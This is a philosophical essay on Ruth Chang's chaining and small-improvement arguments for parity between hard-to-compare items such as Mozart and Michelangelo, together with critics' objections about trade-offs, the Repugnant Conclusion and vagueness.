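If the argument succeeds, some positive relation holds between Mozart and Michelangelo with respect to creativity. It does not follow that Mozart was more creative, even though the argument begins with a sculptor who was plainly less creative than Mozart. That conclusion would require a parallel principle that if Mozart was more creative than a sculptor, a small change to the sculptor in one respect cannot stop Mozart from being more creative.

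The parallel principle must be false, because it leads to a contradiction. If we apply it to the chain from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, it implies that Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo. But if we start with a dreadful composer, who was plainly less creative than Michelangelo, and improve him in small steps until he matches Mozart, it implies that Michelangelo was more creative than Mozart. The small-step principle produces no such contradiction, because both chains lead to the conclusion that the two artists are comparable.

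A small change can therefore end the relation "more creative than" without ending comparability, since another positive relation may take its place. The argument does not establish which relation that is, so Mozart could still be slightly more creative than Michelangelo, slightly less creative, or exactly as creative. People who think that hard comparisons are hard only because of ignorance can accept every premise, since they already believe that one of these three possibilities is true. To conclude that Mozart and Michelangelo are on a par, Chang also has to rule out all three.

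## The small-improvement argument and how it combines with the chain

Chang tries to rule out all three standard relations with the small-improvement argument, which incomparabilists had developed to support their own view. Chang credits it to Ronald de Sousa, whose 1974 version concerned a person's preferences and indifference. Raz later stated it in terms of rational judgements, and Sinnott-Armstrong applied it to the strength of moral requirements.

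### How the argument works

Chang adapts an example from Raz. Suppose that a particular career as a clarinettist is neither better nor worse than a particular career as a lawyer, so that the two might seem equally good. If the clarinettist's salary rises by ten dollars, that career becomes slightly better than it was, but it does not seem to become better than the lawyer's.

In general form, where A+ is a slightly improved version of A:

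1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A is not better than B, not worse than B, and not equally good.

The conclusion follows because equally good things compare in the same way with everything else. If two sticks have the same length, anything longer than one is longer than the other. Likewise, if A and B were equally good, A+, which is better than A, would also be better than B. By the third premise, A+ is not better than B, so A and B are not equally good. By the first premise, neither is better than the other.

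The covering consideration has to stay the same in every premise. Stephen Schiffer and Richard Warner objected that an extra $1,000 might make a legal career better only *as a legal career*, in which case the argument's premises compare the careers in different respects. Chang replies that the argument also works when both careers are legal ones. A career in public interest law may be neither better nor worse, as a legal career, than one in corporate law, and an extra $1,000 for the public interest lawyer need not change that.

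These four steps do not establish incomparability. Incomparabilists reach that conclusion by adding the Trichotomy Thesis.

### The objection that nobody knows which is better

Donald Regan, who believes that one of the three relations always holds, raised an objection that Chang said "looks fatal". The argument is most plausible when A and B are very different, but very different things are the hardest to compare correctly. Regan concludes that in these cases people are not entitled to the first premise and should say only that they do not know which career is better. Christopher Gowans raised the same objection against Sinnott-Armstrong.

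Ignorance would explain people's reactions quite well. Someone who can't tell which of two distant mountains is higher probably still won't be able to tell after learning that one of them is a foot higher than they had thought. It doesn't follow that neither mountain is higher. Chang gives three replies.

*Coffee and tea.* Suppose someone tastes a cup of Sumatra Gold coffee and a cup of Pearl Jasmine tea, and judges that neither tastes better to them. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better to them than the original tea, but not better than the coffee. The comparison is only about which drink tastes better to this person, and people are normally the final authority on that. Regan would have to say that one drink tastes better to them or that the two taste equally good, and that they cannot tell which of these is true.

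Jeff McMahan suggested that the taster might still be wrong, because the memory of the coffee fades before they drink the tea. Chang replaces the drinks with two dresses, one red and one blue, which the person can see side by side.

Regan could accept this and still insist that careers and works of art are different, since nobody has the last word on those. Chang recognises that this would save the Trichotomy Thesis in most cases philosophers care about. But one pair is enough to refute the thesis if the chaining argument works for the same pair. It seems to work here, because stale, watery coffee clearly tastes worse than the jasmine, and a series of small changes in freshness and strength leads from that coffee to the Sumatra Gold.

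A philosophy department's appointments committee must decide which of two candidates, Aye and Bea, has shown the greater philosophical talent in her writings so far. Its members read and argue about all of the candidates' work, ask for opinions from around the world and study the letters of recommendation. They conclude that neither has shown more talent than the other. Chang says that they are not uncertain, because they have positive evidence that neither is better, not just a lack of evidence that one is.

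If Regan is right, careful people make this mistake all the time, and he needs to explain why. Perhaps they make a different mistake in each case, but then it is odd that they always reach the same verdict. Or perhaps they assume that if nobody can find out which candidate is better, neither is. Chang answers that the committee does not reason this way. In 1997 she added that the error is especially hard to explain if the Trichotomy Thesis is a conceptual truth, since people who understand the concept of comparison should not so often overlook what it requires.

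This reply is weaker than the example of coffee and tea. A committee that looks hard for a difference and doesn't find one has good evidence that neither candidate is *much* better, but it could easily have missed a slight lead. People also overlook conceptual truths in other areas, such as probability, so how often people make the judgement is only weak support for it.

Chang's last reply is that some improvements are too small to turn the worse of two things into the better one. She thinks even a philistine who has never looked at a painting can see that this is true of beauty in paintings, so her reply does not depend on anyone's verdict about a particular pair. Similarly, if a career in law is worse than a career in philosophy, a one-dollar raise could not make it the better career.

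Suppose the legal career is worse than the career in philosophy at a very low salary and better at a very high one. If it were always either worse or better, then as its salary rose a dollar at a time, some single dollar would change it from worse to better. No single dollar can do that, so there must be a salary at which it is neither.

The two careers cannot be equally good at that salary either. If they were, fifty cents more would make the legal career better than the career in philosophy, and fifty cents less would make it worse. A one-dollar raise would then again take the legal career from worse to better. So none of the three relations holds at that salary.

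Regan can reply that one more dollar sometimes does make the worse career the better one. On his view, the careers are equally good at some exact salary that nobody knows, and a raise that crosses it takes the legal career from slightly worse to slightly better. This is less strange than it sounds, because a slightly worse career and a slightly better one may hardly differ in value. It is stranger that there should be an exact point at all. Some philosophers think that "better than" is vague here. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objects that the argument cannot be used to distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy.

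### Three claims that cannot all be true

Chang puts the two arguments together. Consider three claims about Mozart and Michelangelo:

- *Comparability:* some positive value relation holds between them with respect to creativity.
- *No standard relation:* neither was more creative than the other, and they were not equally creative.
- *Trichotomy:* if they are comparable, one was more creative or they were equally creative.

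If any two of these claims are true, the third is false. Chang uses the chaining argument to support Comparability and the small-improvement argument to support No standard relation, and concludes that Trichotomy is false. Her opponents each reject something other than Trichotomy.

| Explanation of the hard case | Claim rejected | What its defenders have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | No standard relation | Why careful people so often judge that neither is better |
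| Incomparability | Comparability | How a small change to a sculptor can make him incomparable with Mozart |
| Parity | Trichotomy | What the fourth relation is |

People who think the case is vague usually accept Trichotomy and say it is indeterminate which standard relation holds, so on their view the claim "No standard relation" is not true.

Neither argument alone refutes the Trichotomy Thesis, because Regan can accept the chaining argument's conclusion and Raz can accept the small-improvement argument's. Chang needs both arguments to succeed for the same pair, so doubts about one add to doubts about the other. Someone who is 80 per cent confident that each succeeds, and treats them as independent, should be only 64 per cent confident that both do.

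### Eunice and Eunice*

Chang (1997) also argues for comparability without a long chain. Eunice is a philosopher, and Eunice* is exactly like her except that she is slightly more technically proficient and slightly less clear as a writer. Neither seems to be the more talented philosopher. Eunice+ is slightly more talented than Eunice. Chang thinks it is rational to deny that Eunice+ must also be more talented than Eunice*. So Eunice and Eunice* pass the small-improvement test, and none of the standard relations holds between them. But Chang finds it implausible that two philosophers so nearly equal in merit could be incomparable, so she infers that they are comparable in some other way.

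Chang uses the same pair against the argument from multiple rankings. Defenders of that argument say there are several legitimate ways to weigh the parts of philosophical talent, and that two philosophers are incomparable if different weightings rank them differently. Eunice* ranks higher if technical proficiency matters a great deal, and Eunice ranks higher if clarity matters more. The argument therefore implies that they are incomparable, which Chang regards as a reason to reject it.

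The example avoids any worry about what happens over hundreds of small steps, but a critic could say that Eunice and Eunice* differ so little that "more talented" is too vague to rank them. Chang's later essay *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion* (2022) encourages this reading. She writes there that indeterminacy in comparison is most plausible when two things are extremely similar in every relevant way and differ only marginally. Her example is a pair of poems that differ by one comma, but Eunice and Eunice* also seem to fit the description.

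An incomparabilist can also question whether similar items must be comparable, since (10, 9) and (9, 10) are very similar but incomparable under the rule that allows no trade-offs. But people do weigh clarity against technical proficiency, which makes Chang's example persuasive for near-duplicates. Mozart and Michelangelo are not near-duplicates, so Chang still needs the chain to show that they are comparable.

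### Why may a small step turn "worse" into "on a par"?

Both of Chang's main arguments rest on intuitions about small changes: in the abstract version of the small-improvement argument, that a tiny improvement cannot turn something worse into something better, and in the chaining argument, that a small change cannot turn comparability into incomparability. But on Chang's view, Talentlessi was less creative than Mozart, and Michelangelo was on a par with Mozart. So somewhere between Talentlessi and Michelangelo, a small step, perhaps no more than a slightly steadier hand, must take a sculptor from being less creative than Mozart to being on a par with him.

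Chang finds it incredible that a steadier hand could make someone incomparable with Mozart. Why should it be easier to believe that a steadier hand puts someone on a par with him?

Chang's account of value relations in *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion* (2016) suggests an answer. It describes the evaluative difference between two things by its size and by whether it favours one of them. If one thing is better, the difference has some size and favours that thing. If the two are on a par, the difference has some size but favours neither. If they are equally good, the difference is zero, and if they are incomparable, there is no evaluative difference between them, not even a zero one.

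In 1997, Chang compared differences in value to distances. London and Glasgow are 345 air miles apart whichever city one starts from, although Glasgow lies to the north. She thinks that differences in value can be like this, except that they need not have any underlying direction.

On this account, when a sculptor goes from being less creative than Mozart to being on a par with him, the difference between them no longer favours Mozart but still exists. If the sculptor instead became incomparable with Mozart, the difference would disappear. Something has to change at the boundary, but losing the direction of a difference seems a smaller change than losing the difference itself, which is a reason to treat the two steps differently.

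Chang's view about choice gives her another reason. She holds that nobody can be justified in choosing one of two incomparable options over the other, whereas people can choose rationally between options on a par. If she is right, a one-dollar raise that made two careers incomparable would rule out a justified choice between them, but a raise that put them on a par would not. Some incomparabilists deny that incomparability rules out justified choice. Elizabeth Anderson, for example, thinks that rational norms can justify a choice between incomparable options.

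In *Parity Defined in Terms of*, Carlson argues that the analogy with distance does not support Chang's account of differences. If the distance between two things reflects how much each has of some property, such as being northerly, then there is an underlying difference that favours one of them after all. If the difference has nothing to do with how good the two things are, it is unclear why it counts as an *evaluative* difference. Chang could say that value has two dimensions, quantity and quality, and that parity concerns quality, but she would then have to explain what the quality dimension is.

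The other objection concerns how the direction disappears. Chang borrows a picture from Adam Morton in which things stand at the corners of a diamond, with higher corners better than lower ones. She draws a horizontal line between the left and right corners to represent parity. Suppose Mozart is at the left corner and a sculptor climbs the right-hand side from the bottom. Mozart's lead shrinks gradually until the sculptor is level with him. One more small step would put the sculptor above Mozart, and so make the sculptor the more creative of the two. But in the small-improvement argument, a step that small does not make the sculptor more creative than Mozart.

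If many neighbouring sculptors are on a par with Mozart, his lead must stop favouring him before it reaches zero. Chang might say that a lead favours Mozart only if it is large enough, given how different his and the sculptor's kinds of creativity were. This is plausible, but an incomparabilist can use the same idea to explain why comparability ends.

So Chang can explain why a step to parity is less drastic than a step to incomparability, but her explanation helps only those who already find it credible that a difference can have a size without favouring either side, and many philosophers doubt this.

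### The Repugnant Conclusion

Chang has applied the same ideas to a puzzle from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In a series of possible worlds, the first, A, contains many people, all with excellent lives. Each later world contains many more people than the one before, but their lives are very slightly less good. A large enough gain in numbers seems to outweigh the slight loss, so each world seems better than the one before. "Better than" is transitive, so the last world, Z, would be better than A. But Z contains a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living. Parfit called this result the Repugnant Conclusion.

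Chang proposes that some world in the series is on a par with its predecessor instead of better. The sequence of improvements then breaks, so nothing follows about whether Z is better than A. To support this, she has to show that the two worlds are not incomparable, which she argues using a very short chain. Suppose P contains a million people with good lives, and Q contains a million and a half people with very slightly less good lives.

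1. Let P+ be a world with as many people as Q and lives as good as those in P. P+ is better than P, so P+ and P are comparable.
2. Q differs from P+ only in that its people have slightly less good lives.
3. By the small-step principle, such a small difference in one respect cannot make Q incomparable with P.
4. So P and Q are comparable.

In 2002 Chang stated the principle only for very different items, but the 2022 version applies to any two items that differ in value, including neighbouring worlds.

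She then rules out the standard relations. It would be very odd if Q were worse than P, since Q has 50% more people and their lives are only slightly less good. If Q and P were equally good, adding a few people to Q would make it better than P, and the slide towards Z would start again. Chang also rejects vagueness and indeterminacy, and concludes that there is a zone of worlds each on a par with the one before.

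The zone must contain more than one such step. Chang takes the proof from Toby Handfield. Suppose that A is better than Z, that Q is on a par with P, and that every world after A except Q is better than its predecessor. Then P is better than A, and Z is better than Q, because the better world in each pair comes later in the series. Since A is better than Z, P must be better than Q, which contradicts the assumption that they are on a par.

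Chang's main reason for preferring parity to other solutions is a principle she calls Compensation, which says that a large gain in quantity can make up for a small loss in quality. She compares it to adding orange essence to a chocolate cake that lacks vanilla. The orange can make up for the missing vanilla, so that the cake is no worse than the original and still comparable with it. Similarly, a world of 1,000 people at quality 99 is worse than a world of 1,000 people at quality 100, but adding 500 more people at quality 99 may put the two worlds on a par. The addition then makes up for the loss without making the second world better. On the incomparabilist solution, she argues, the loss is not made up, because no positive relation holds between the worlds.

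She also argues that incomparability would produce a strange pattern. Along the chain, worlds would be better than their predecessors, then incomparable with them, and then perhaps better again, even though each step makes the same kind of change. But her own solution has the same pattern with parity in place of incomparability, so the strangeness counts equally against both views.

Handfield and Wlodek Rabinowicz raise a further difficulty. If adding enough people to Q made it better than P, the series could use the larger Q instead, and the slide towards Z would continue. So Q has to remain on a par with P however many people it contains, even a googol (1 followed by a hundred zeros). Chang accepts this. She thinks that values have "neighbourhoods", such as a world with vast numbers of people living at subsistence, and that in some neighbourhoods extra quantity stops affecting how things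 compare. She suggests, for instance, that 65 years of excruciating torture and 70 years of slightly less excruciating torture are on a par in painfulness, because either would ruin any chance of a normal life.

This commits Chang to the view that a very small loss of well-being can have a very large effect. If P+ has a googol of people, each as well off as the people in P, it is better than P by the reasoning in her short chain. If everyone in P+ were very slightly worse off, it would be an enlarged version of Q, which is only on a par with P and would not become better than P however many people were added. An incomparabilist faces the same difficulty, but Chang finds permanent incomparability much less credible than permanent parity because, in her view, neighbourhoods explain why parity is permanent. She admits in a note that people who accept the Trichotomy Thesis could, strictly speaking,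 appeal to neighbourhoods too, although she thinks they would have trouble defending the idea.

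## When a chain of small steps can be built

The chaining argument needs a chain to apply the small-step principle to, so it also relies on what Chang calls the existential claim. This is the claim that for at least one pair like Mozart and Michelangelo, where neither item is better and the two are not equally good, a series of small changes, each in a single respect, leads from one item to something clearly comparable with the other.

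One pair is enough to refute the Trichotomy Thesis, so a critic has to claim that no such pair can be linked by a chain. Chang calls this "an extraordinary claim" in her Oxford thesis. A critic might argue that very different things are incomparable however good or bad they are, but the comparison of Mozart with Talentlessi already counts against that. Chang takes another objection more seriously, that a change may look small and confined to one respect without being so.

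### Raises that bring in a new value

Each step in a chain may change only one merit, but the steps can add up to a change large enough to introduce another. Chang compares a career in hang gliding with a legal career that pays $82,000 a year, which she gives as the median American income at the time. A series of small raises brings the lawyer's pay to $515,600, the average income of the richest 1 per cent of American households. At that income the lawyer belongs to a social elite, and membership may have value beyond the money.

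The richer legal career may be clearly better than the hang-gliding career, but the small-step principle can't extend comparability down to the $82,000 career if one of the raises did more than add money. In steps of $100, the chain has 4,336 links. Suppose that the lawyer joins the elite on reaching $400,000. The principle applies to every raise except that one, so the argument would cover legal careers that pay $400,000 or more but not the original career. Smaller raises wouldn't help, because one of them would still have to cross the $400,000 threshold.

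Chang offers two repairs. One is to give the earlier careers a poor version of the new value. For example, the lawyer on $82,000 might be invited to a rich client's garden party once a year. Every career on the chain then includes some social standing, which can rise in its own small steps between pay raises.

This changes the career at the bottom of the chain, so the argument applies to a lawyer with a garden party, not to the original lawyer. Chang can accept that because she needs only one hard pair, and the altered pair is probably as hard to compare as the original. A yearly garden party hardly seems enough to settle a hard choice between law and hang gliding. The repair also requires salary and standing to vary separately, which is impossible where income alone fixes a person's standing. Chang says only that the repair works in some cases.

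The other repair uses two chains that meet:

1. Raise the lawyer's salary in small steps to, say, $300,000, and stop before elite membership begins.
2. Make the hang-gliding career worse in small steps, with fewer flights, duller sites and lower pay, until it is dismal.
3. The $300,000 legal career is clearly better than the dismal hang-gliding career, so the two are comparable.
4. Lower the lawyer's salary in small steps to $82,000. By the small-step principle, the original legal career is comparable with the dismal hang-gliding career.
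5. Undo the damage to the hang-gliding career in small steps. By the same principle, the original legal career is comparable with the original hang-gliding career.

Chang does the same in her thesis with the lawyer and the philosopher. For anyone who doubts that a legal career paying several million dollars a year is better than the philosopher's, she worsens the philosopher's career until it brings very little pay, a near certainty of being a victim of crime and only trivial insight. Since she can adjust both careers, she regards the existence of a chain as "almost incontrovertible".

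That may be too confident, because worsening a career can also bring in something new. If the hang glider's pay falls far enough, the career brings poverty, which is more than just having less money. Using two chains helps because neither has to go as far, but nothing guarantees that, for every pair, both can stop before something new comes in. The claim is still very plausible for a single pair, but proving that *all* hard cases are comparable would take much more.

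### Does the chain really end at Talentlessi?

Chang thinks the problem of new values does not arise for Mozart, Michelangelo and Talentlessi. Andersson (2017), in *How It All Relates*, a doctoral thesis at Lund University, finds a different gap in this example. Small steps must lead from Michelangelo to Talentlessi, and Talentlessi must be clearly less creative than Mozart. Andersson thinks each condition is easy to meet separately. Anyone can construct a sculptor by repeatedly making Michelangelo slightly worse, or imagine one who is plainly less creative than Mozart. But nothing guarantees that these are the same sculptor. The one constructed from Michelangelo might be incomparable with Mozart.

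This doubt is hard to sustain, because whoever constructs the chain chooses which merits to reduce and when to stop. If Michelangelo lost nearly all his skill, his sense of proportion and his ideas, he would botch everything he carved. How creative this reduced sculptor is depends on the merits he has, so it can't matter whether someone imagined him from scratch or arrived at him by reducing Michelangelo's merits.

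Andersson has a more awkward objection, that Chang begs the question. Suppose that small steps can bridge every difference between two things. Mozart is comparable with himself, and small steps lead from him to Michelangelo, so the small-step principle implies that the two are comparable, without any need for Talentlessi. Andersson's point is that, given this plausible assumption about differences, Chang's principle leads directly to the conclusion she wants. *Parity and Comparability* adds that the principle severely limits the space for incomparability.

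Chang's definition of a small step provides a partial answer. A step that adds a new kind of merit does not count as small, and turning Mozart into Michelangelo means replacing his musical merits with sculptural ones. But her repair weakens this answer. If Mozart gets a feeble talent for carving and Michelangelo a feeble talent for composing, the two men have the same kinds of merit, and small steps might lead from one to the other.

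So Chang may have to allow the shortcut. It doesn't make her argument invalid, and it relies on the same principle as the longer route through Talentlessi. But it suggests that the easy comparison between Mozart and Talentlessi supports her conclusion less than it first appears to, and that her argument depends almost entirely on the small-step principle.

### Goods that no improvement can reach

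A chain may also fail because one good is so far above another that no improvement in the lesser good could make it as good. Chang raises this possibility in a note to the small-improvement argument. The abstract version of that argument fails if no improvement could make a legal career better than the philosopher's.

The chaining argument only needs a chain that reaches one clearly comparable item, whether better or worse. If a close friendship is better than any sum of money, no series of increases will make the money better than the friendship, but the two are already comparable, so there is no hard case to resolve. The argument would be blocked only if two goods were so different that neither improving nor worsening them ever made them clearly comparable.

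Chang thinks such cases are hard to find because a superb instance of one good is usually comparable with a pitiful instance of another. Her thesis also questions proposed examples of superiority. In Tribe's example, it seems that no number of desserts could make up for the slightest loss of movement in one's limbs. Griffin replied that this impression reflects the limits of human experience, since people tire of desserts and live short lives. An immortal who never tired of ice cream, French pastries and fine claret might reasonably give up a little movement in one toe for an endless supply.

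Chang adds that people cross busy roads to buy something sweet. They accept a small risk to their limbs, which would be irrational if no number of desserts could be worth any loss of movement. A defender of Tribe could say that people ignore tiny risks rather than weigh them. But crossing the road seems reasonable even after thinking about the risk.

Chang proposes that a higher good is better than a lower one only above a certain quality, replacing the view that any amount of the higher good is better than any amount of the lower one. For example, donating a kidney to a friend is part of a close friendship and is better than any luxury, but meeting the friend for coffee is not better than twenty million dollars. A chain can still be built under this proposal, because small steps can take the friendship below the threshold. Andersson also cites a 2005 result by Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek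 Rabinowicz that a sequence of small evaluative steps can lead from a superior item to an inferior one.

Andersson and Garcia (2025), in *Persistent Value Relations*, defend superiority without relying on infinite value. They explain it by the inherent properties of the things compared, and argue that equality and parity can also persist as amounts change. If they are right, adding more of one good may never settle which is better, so a chain might have to change the good's quality as well as its amount.

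### Rules that allow no trade-offs

A chain of small steps can establish comparability only if the small-step principle applies to it. Chang accepts that the principle fails under the Pareto rule for social outcomes, which leaves (10, 9) and (9, 10) incomparable.

If the first person's well-being in (9, 10) rises from 9 to 10, the outcome becomes (10, 10), which is better than (10, 9) because the second person is better off and nobody is worse off. So a small change in one respect has made an outcome that was incomparable with (10, 9) better than it. The reverse change makes the two outcomes incomparable again, which the principle rules out. The same happens with a smaller change, such as from 10 to 9.99, since (9.99, 10) is also incomparable with (10, 9).

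A chain shows where comparability ends. We can compare (9, 10) with (0, 9), then (1, 9), and so on. Every outcome up to (9, 9) is worse than (9, 10), because the second person is worse off and nobody is better off. The next outcome, (10, 9), is better for the first person and worse for the second, so the rule no longer ranks it against (9, 10).

In response to this problem, Chang restricted the principle to cases where people can balance one merit against another, as they do when they weigh a high salary against pleasant working conditions. The Pareto rule allows no such balancing, and Chang allows that items may be incomparable where balancing is impossible. She thinks we have to check in each hard case whether the principle applies, but she sees no general rule in the usual cases that would make the items incomparable.

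### Does the restriction beg the question?

Incomparabilists deny that people can balance the merits in a hard case, so they may say that Chang has written her conclusion into the principle. Boot makes a version of this objection in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, using careers scored for salary and working environment:

| Career | Salary | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 |
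| B | 5 | 10 |
| C | 1 | 5 |

Career C is worse than B in both respects, so we can see that B is better without making a trade-off. This remains true as C's salary rises to 5. At 6, C pays better than B but is still a worse place to work, so comparing them requires a trade-off. Boot points out that Chang and the incomparabilists disagree about whether that trade-off is possible. So the fact that the earlier careers are comparable with B is no evidence that the later ones are. Comparability becomes doubtful at the same kind of point where it ends in the Pareto chain.

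The chain could instead start with a career that scores 6 for salary and 5 for environment. Boot replies that anyone who judges this career worse than B has already assumed that five points of environment can outweigh one point of salary. If the salary advantage were only a few cents, people could ignore it, but that would not be weighing it against environment. Boot calls it the "insignificant amount fallacy" to infer from such a case that larger advantages are comparable too.

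Andersson objects that the intuition behind the principle did not distinguish careers from Pareto cases. Since it was wrong about the Pareto cases, he questions whether we should trust it about careers. He adds that if a small change can bring in a new value, as Chang admits, perhaps it can also bring in incomparability. He also thinks it may look ad hoc to confine incomparability to cases that a rule generates.

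The best reply is that the restriction requires only that people can sometimes weigh salary against working conditions, not that they can do so for A and B. There is independent evidence that they sometimes can. The archivist has a better career than the call-centre agent, even though the agent's extra $10,000 is not negligible. Under the Pareto rule the two careers would be incomparable, since each is better in one respect. People who judge the archivist's career better are therefore not using that rule, and they can agree on this without having decided anything about A and B.

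The same pair also makes a better starting point for a chain. Under the Pareto rule, comparability ends at the small step that creates a conflict. Before that step, one outcome is worse for somebody and better for nobody, and after it, each is better for somebody. The call-centre job, by contrast, can be improved in small steps until it becomes the banker's career without creating a new conflict, because every job along the way pays better than the archivist's and is less pleasant. If comparability ended somewhere on this chain, it would end between two nearly identical jobs with the same pattern of advantages. This is a reason to trust the intuition about careers even though it fails for the Pareto rule, and it makes the restriction look less ad hoc.

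Andersson rejects the chaining argument, but he regards incomparability that comes from a rule as highly artificial, which helps Chang. The philosopher John Broome doubts that "Pareto-better" is a complete comparative in its own right, and Andersson notes that it is hard to find an adjective that it is the comparative of. One thing can also be better than another without being Pareto-better. If ordinary comparisons rarely follow such a rule, Chang loses little by setting those cases aside.

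An incomparabilist can still accept the verdict about the archivist and say that weighing works only when one advantage is much larger than the other. But this position has no definite cutoff, unlike the Pareto rule, whose cutoff is the point where trade-offs begin, so it fits best with a vague boundary between comparable and incomparable careers.

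## Is the chaining argument a sorites?

If the boundary between comparable and incomparable items is vague, the chaining argument may be a sorites, a fallacious chain of reasoning that exploits a vague word. Chang acknowledged in 2002 that her arguments "look suspiciously like sorites arguments".

### How a sorites goes wrong

Elson gives the following example:

1. Someone with £1 is not rich.
2. If someone with a certain sum is not rich, someone with £1 more is not rich either.
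3. So someone with a million pounds is not rich.

The conclusion follows from applying the second premise 999,999 times, but it is plainly false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox*, most theorists of vagueness think that such arguments contain a defect that philosophers can find, though they disagree about what it is. The second premise is the most obvious place to look for it. The premise seems true because a pound is a small sum, but "rich" has no clear boundary, and applying the premise repeatedly can move someone from one side to the other without a noticeable change at any step.

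The chaining argument has the same form, with "comparable with Mozart" in place of "not rich" and a small change to a sculptor in place of an extra pound.

An argument can have this form and still be sound. Chang points out that zero is a natural number, and that if any number N is a natural number then so is N + 1. It follows that 1, 2, 3 and every later number are natural numbers. This is mathematical induction, and it is sound however many steps it takes, because "natural number" has no borderline cases. So the question is whether "comparable with Mozart" is vague like "rich" or precise like "natural number". Elson thinks Chang has to show that it is not vague, because her argument has the form of a sorites.

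### Chang's defence

Chang notes that vague adjectives such as "red", "round" and "bald" come in degrees. One man can be balder than another, but two things do not seem to be more or less comparable. One thing may be much better or slightly better than another, and in both cases the two are simply comparable. Chang says that comparability seems to be a toggle, either on or off.

She doubts that this is decisive, and it probably isn't. We don't say that one water droplet is more a part of a cloud than another, but it can be unclear whether a droplet at the edge is part of the cloud. We may also be able to define degrees of comparability, for instance by counting how many reasonable ways of weighing two artists' merits favour the same one.

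Chang then takes up the simpler question of whether hard cases are borderline cases of "better", "worse" or "equally good". She argues that if they are not, they are not borderline cases of "comparable" either. Suppose Mozart was definitely not more creative than Michelangelo, definitely not less creative and definitely not equally creative. If it were still unclear whether they are comparable, there would have to be some fourth relation that might hold between them, and anyone who accepts this has admitted that parity is possible.

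Chang argues that hard cases are not borderline cases of the three standard relations. She compares them with Herbert, who is neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. People who are inclined to call Herbert bald are also inclined to call him not bald. By contrast, the appointments committee that studied the work of Aye and Bea was inclined to judge that Aye had not shown more talent than Bea, but was not inclined to judge that Aye had shown more.

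Ryan Wasserman objected that "bald" describes one person while "more talented than" relates two, and that this might explain why the cases feel different. A fairer test would be a borderline case of "balder than". Chang replied in 2022 that she sees no such difference in the relevant cases. But people may disagree about how hard cases feel. Someone comparing Mozart with Michelangelo might lean towards Mozart after hearing *Don Giovanni* and towards Michelangelo after visiting the Sistine Chapel. Chang allows that the force of the argument from how the cases feel may not be clear, and she relies more on an argument about tossing a coin.

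### What a coin toss can settle

Chang imagines that Jack must sort things into two piles, depending on whether a description, such as "bald", is true or false of them. He knows all the relevant facts, understands the words in the normal way, and has no outside reason, such as a prize or a deadline, to prefer either pile. Herbert is a borderline case of baldness, so Jack may toss a coin to decide where to put him. If Jill puts Herbert in the other pile, she and Jack do not really disagree, because each has made an arbitrary decision.

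Jack must then decide whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo. Chang holds that this time he should not decide by tossing a coin. If Jill gives a different answer, she and Jack have a real disagreement, and each can offer arguments. Chang finds this clearest in moral cases. Suppose it is hard to say whether keeping a particular promise is morally better than making many people very happy. If Jack tosses a coin, he still does not know the answer. Chang says that an arbitrary answer in a hard case leaves a "resolutional remainder", meaning that the question is still open. Borderline cases leave no remainder, so she concludes that hard cases are not borderline cases.

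A critic might say that choosing how to weigh the parts of creativity is as arbitrary as choosing how to make "bald" precise, since both can be done in several acceptable ways. Chang answers that people can argue about weightings. Whether originality matters more than clarity in philosophy is a serious question, unlike whether "bald" should mean having fewer than a thousand hairs. A critic might also say that words like "better" are vague even though people can always argue about how to apply them. Chang replies that this would be a new kind of vagueness, since all existing accounts of vagueness, except those that reduce it to ignorance, allow people to settle borderline cases arbitrarily.

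Some defenders of vagueness explain the remainder as anxiety about important choices, or as unease at knowing that equally competent people might choose differently. Chang rejects these explanations because the remainder is not a feeling. If a teacher arbitrarily declares that Timmy's finger painting is more beautiful than Tommy's, she may feel comfortable, but she has not settled which painting is more beautiful.

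Zeller (2025) argues in *Against metaphysics by fiat* that a coin toss doesn't settle Herbert's case either. Herbert resembles bald people in some ways and people who are not bald in others, so there are reasons for each answer. Zeller thinks only conclusive reasons can settle the question, and a coin toss doesn't provide any. An official in charge of a ball game could make a ball landing on the goal line count as a goal by declaring that it does, but nobody has that authority over the word "bald".

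Zeller seems right that the coin settles only which pile Herbert goes into. Chang could still defend a weaker contrast between baldness and creativity. Once Jack and Jill agree about the number and arrangement of Herbert's hairs, they have little left to argue about, but they could agree about every symphony and statue and still argue about creativity. Chang's own example of a vague value word suggests that this difference doesn't arise only because creativity is a value and baldness is not. If someone adds Chanel No. 5 to a pile of excrement one drop at a time, the pile will eventually stop smelling disgusting, and she thinks it is arbitrary where to draw the line.

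Chang added another argument in 2022. Suppose that a career in banking and a career in interior design are hard to compare. Someone chooses design and is then offered the same banking job without its year-end bonus. If this comparison is also hard, they may switch to banking and end up with a worse career than one they could have had. Chang calls this "normative leakage" and thinks that a rational person may make these choices, since people are free to change direction in life. Broome, who believes that hard comparisons are vague, holds that anyone who makes this pair of choices must have gone wrong somewhere, and Chang's argument will not persuade readers who share this judgement.

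Even if these arguments succeed, they count only against people who think hard cases are borderline cases. Incomparabilists also believe that neither artist was more creative, so they can agree that Jack's coin cannot make Mozart the more creative one. Many would allow people to change careers in the way she describes. But Chang designed the chaining argument to persuade incomparabilists, and they can offer a different explanation of where the vagueness lies.

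### Elson's dilemma

Elson grants, for the sake of argument, that Mozart and Michelangelo are not a borderline case. He then argues that the chaining argument fails whether the zone of sculptors incomparable with Mozart has a vague edge or a sharp one.

Suppose the boundary between sculptors who are comparable with Mozart and those who are not is vague. Some sculptors, including Talentlessi, are definitely less creative than Mozart and so comparable with him. Others, including Michelangelo, are definitely incomparable with him. It is unclear whether the sculptors in between are less creative than Mozart or incomparable with him. "Comparable with Mozart" is then vague in the same way as "rich". A millionaire is definitely rich, and the borderline cases are people with much less money.

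Chang's defence does not address this possibility because it concerns only Michelangelo. Proving that a millionaire is not a borderline case of being rich would not save the argument about the million pounds. Proving that Michelangelo is not a borderline case does not save the chain either, because the vagueness lies among the sculptors below him. In 2002 Chang imagined an incomparabilist saying that it is indeterminate where on the chain comparability begins. But she took this to mean that it would be indeterminate whether Mozart or Michelangelo was better, which doesn't follow.

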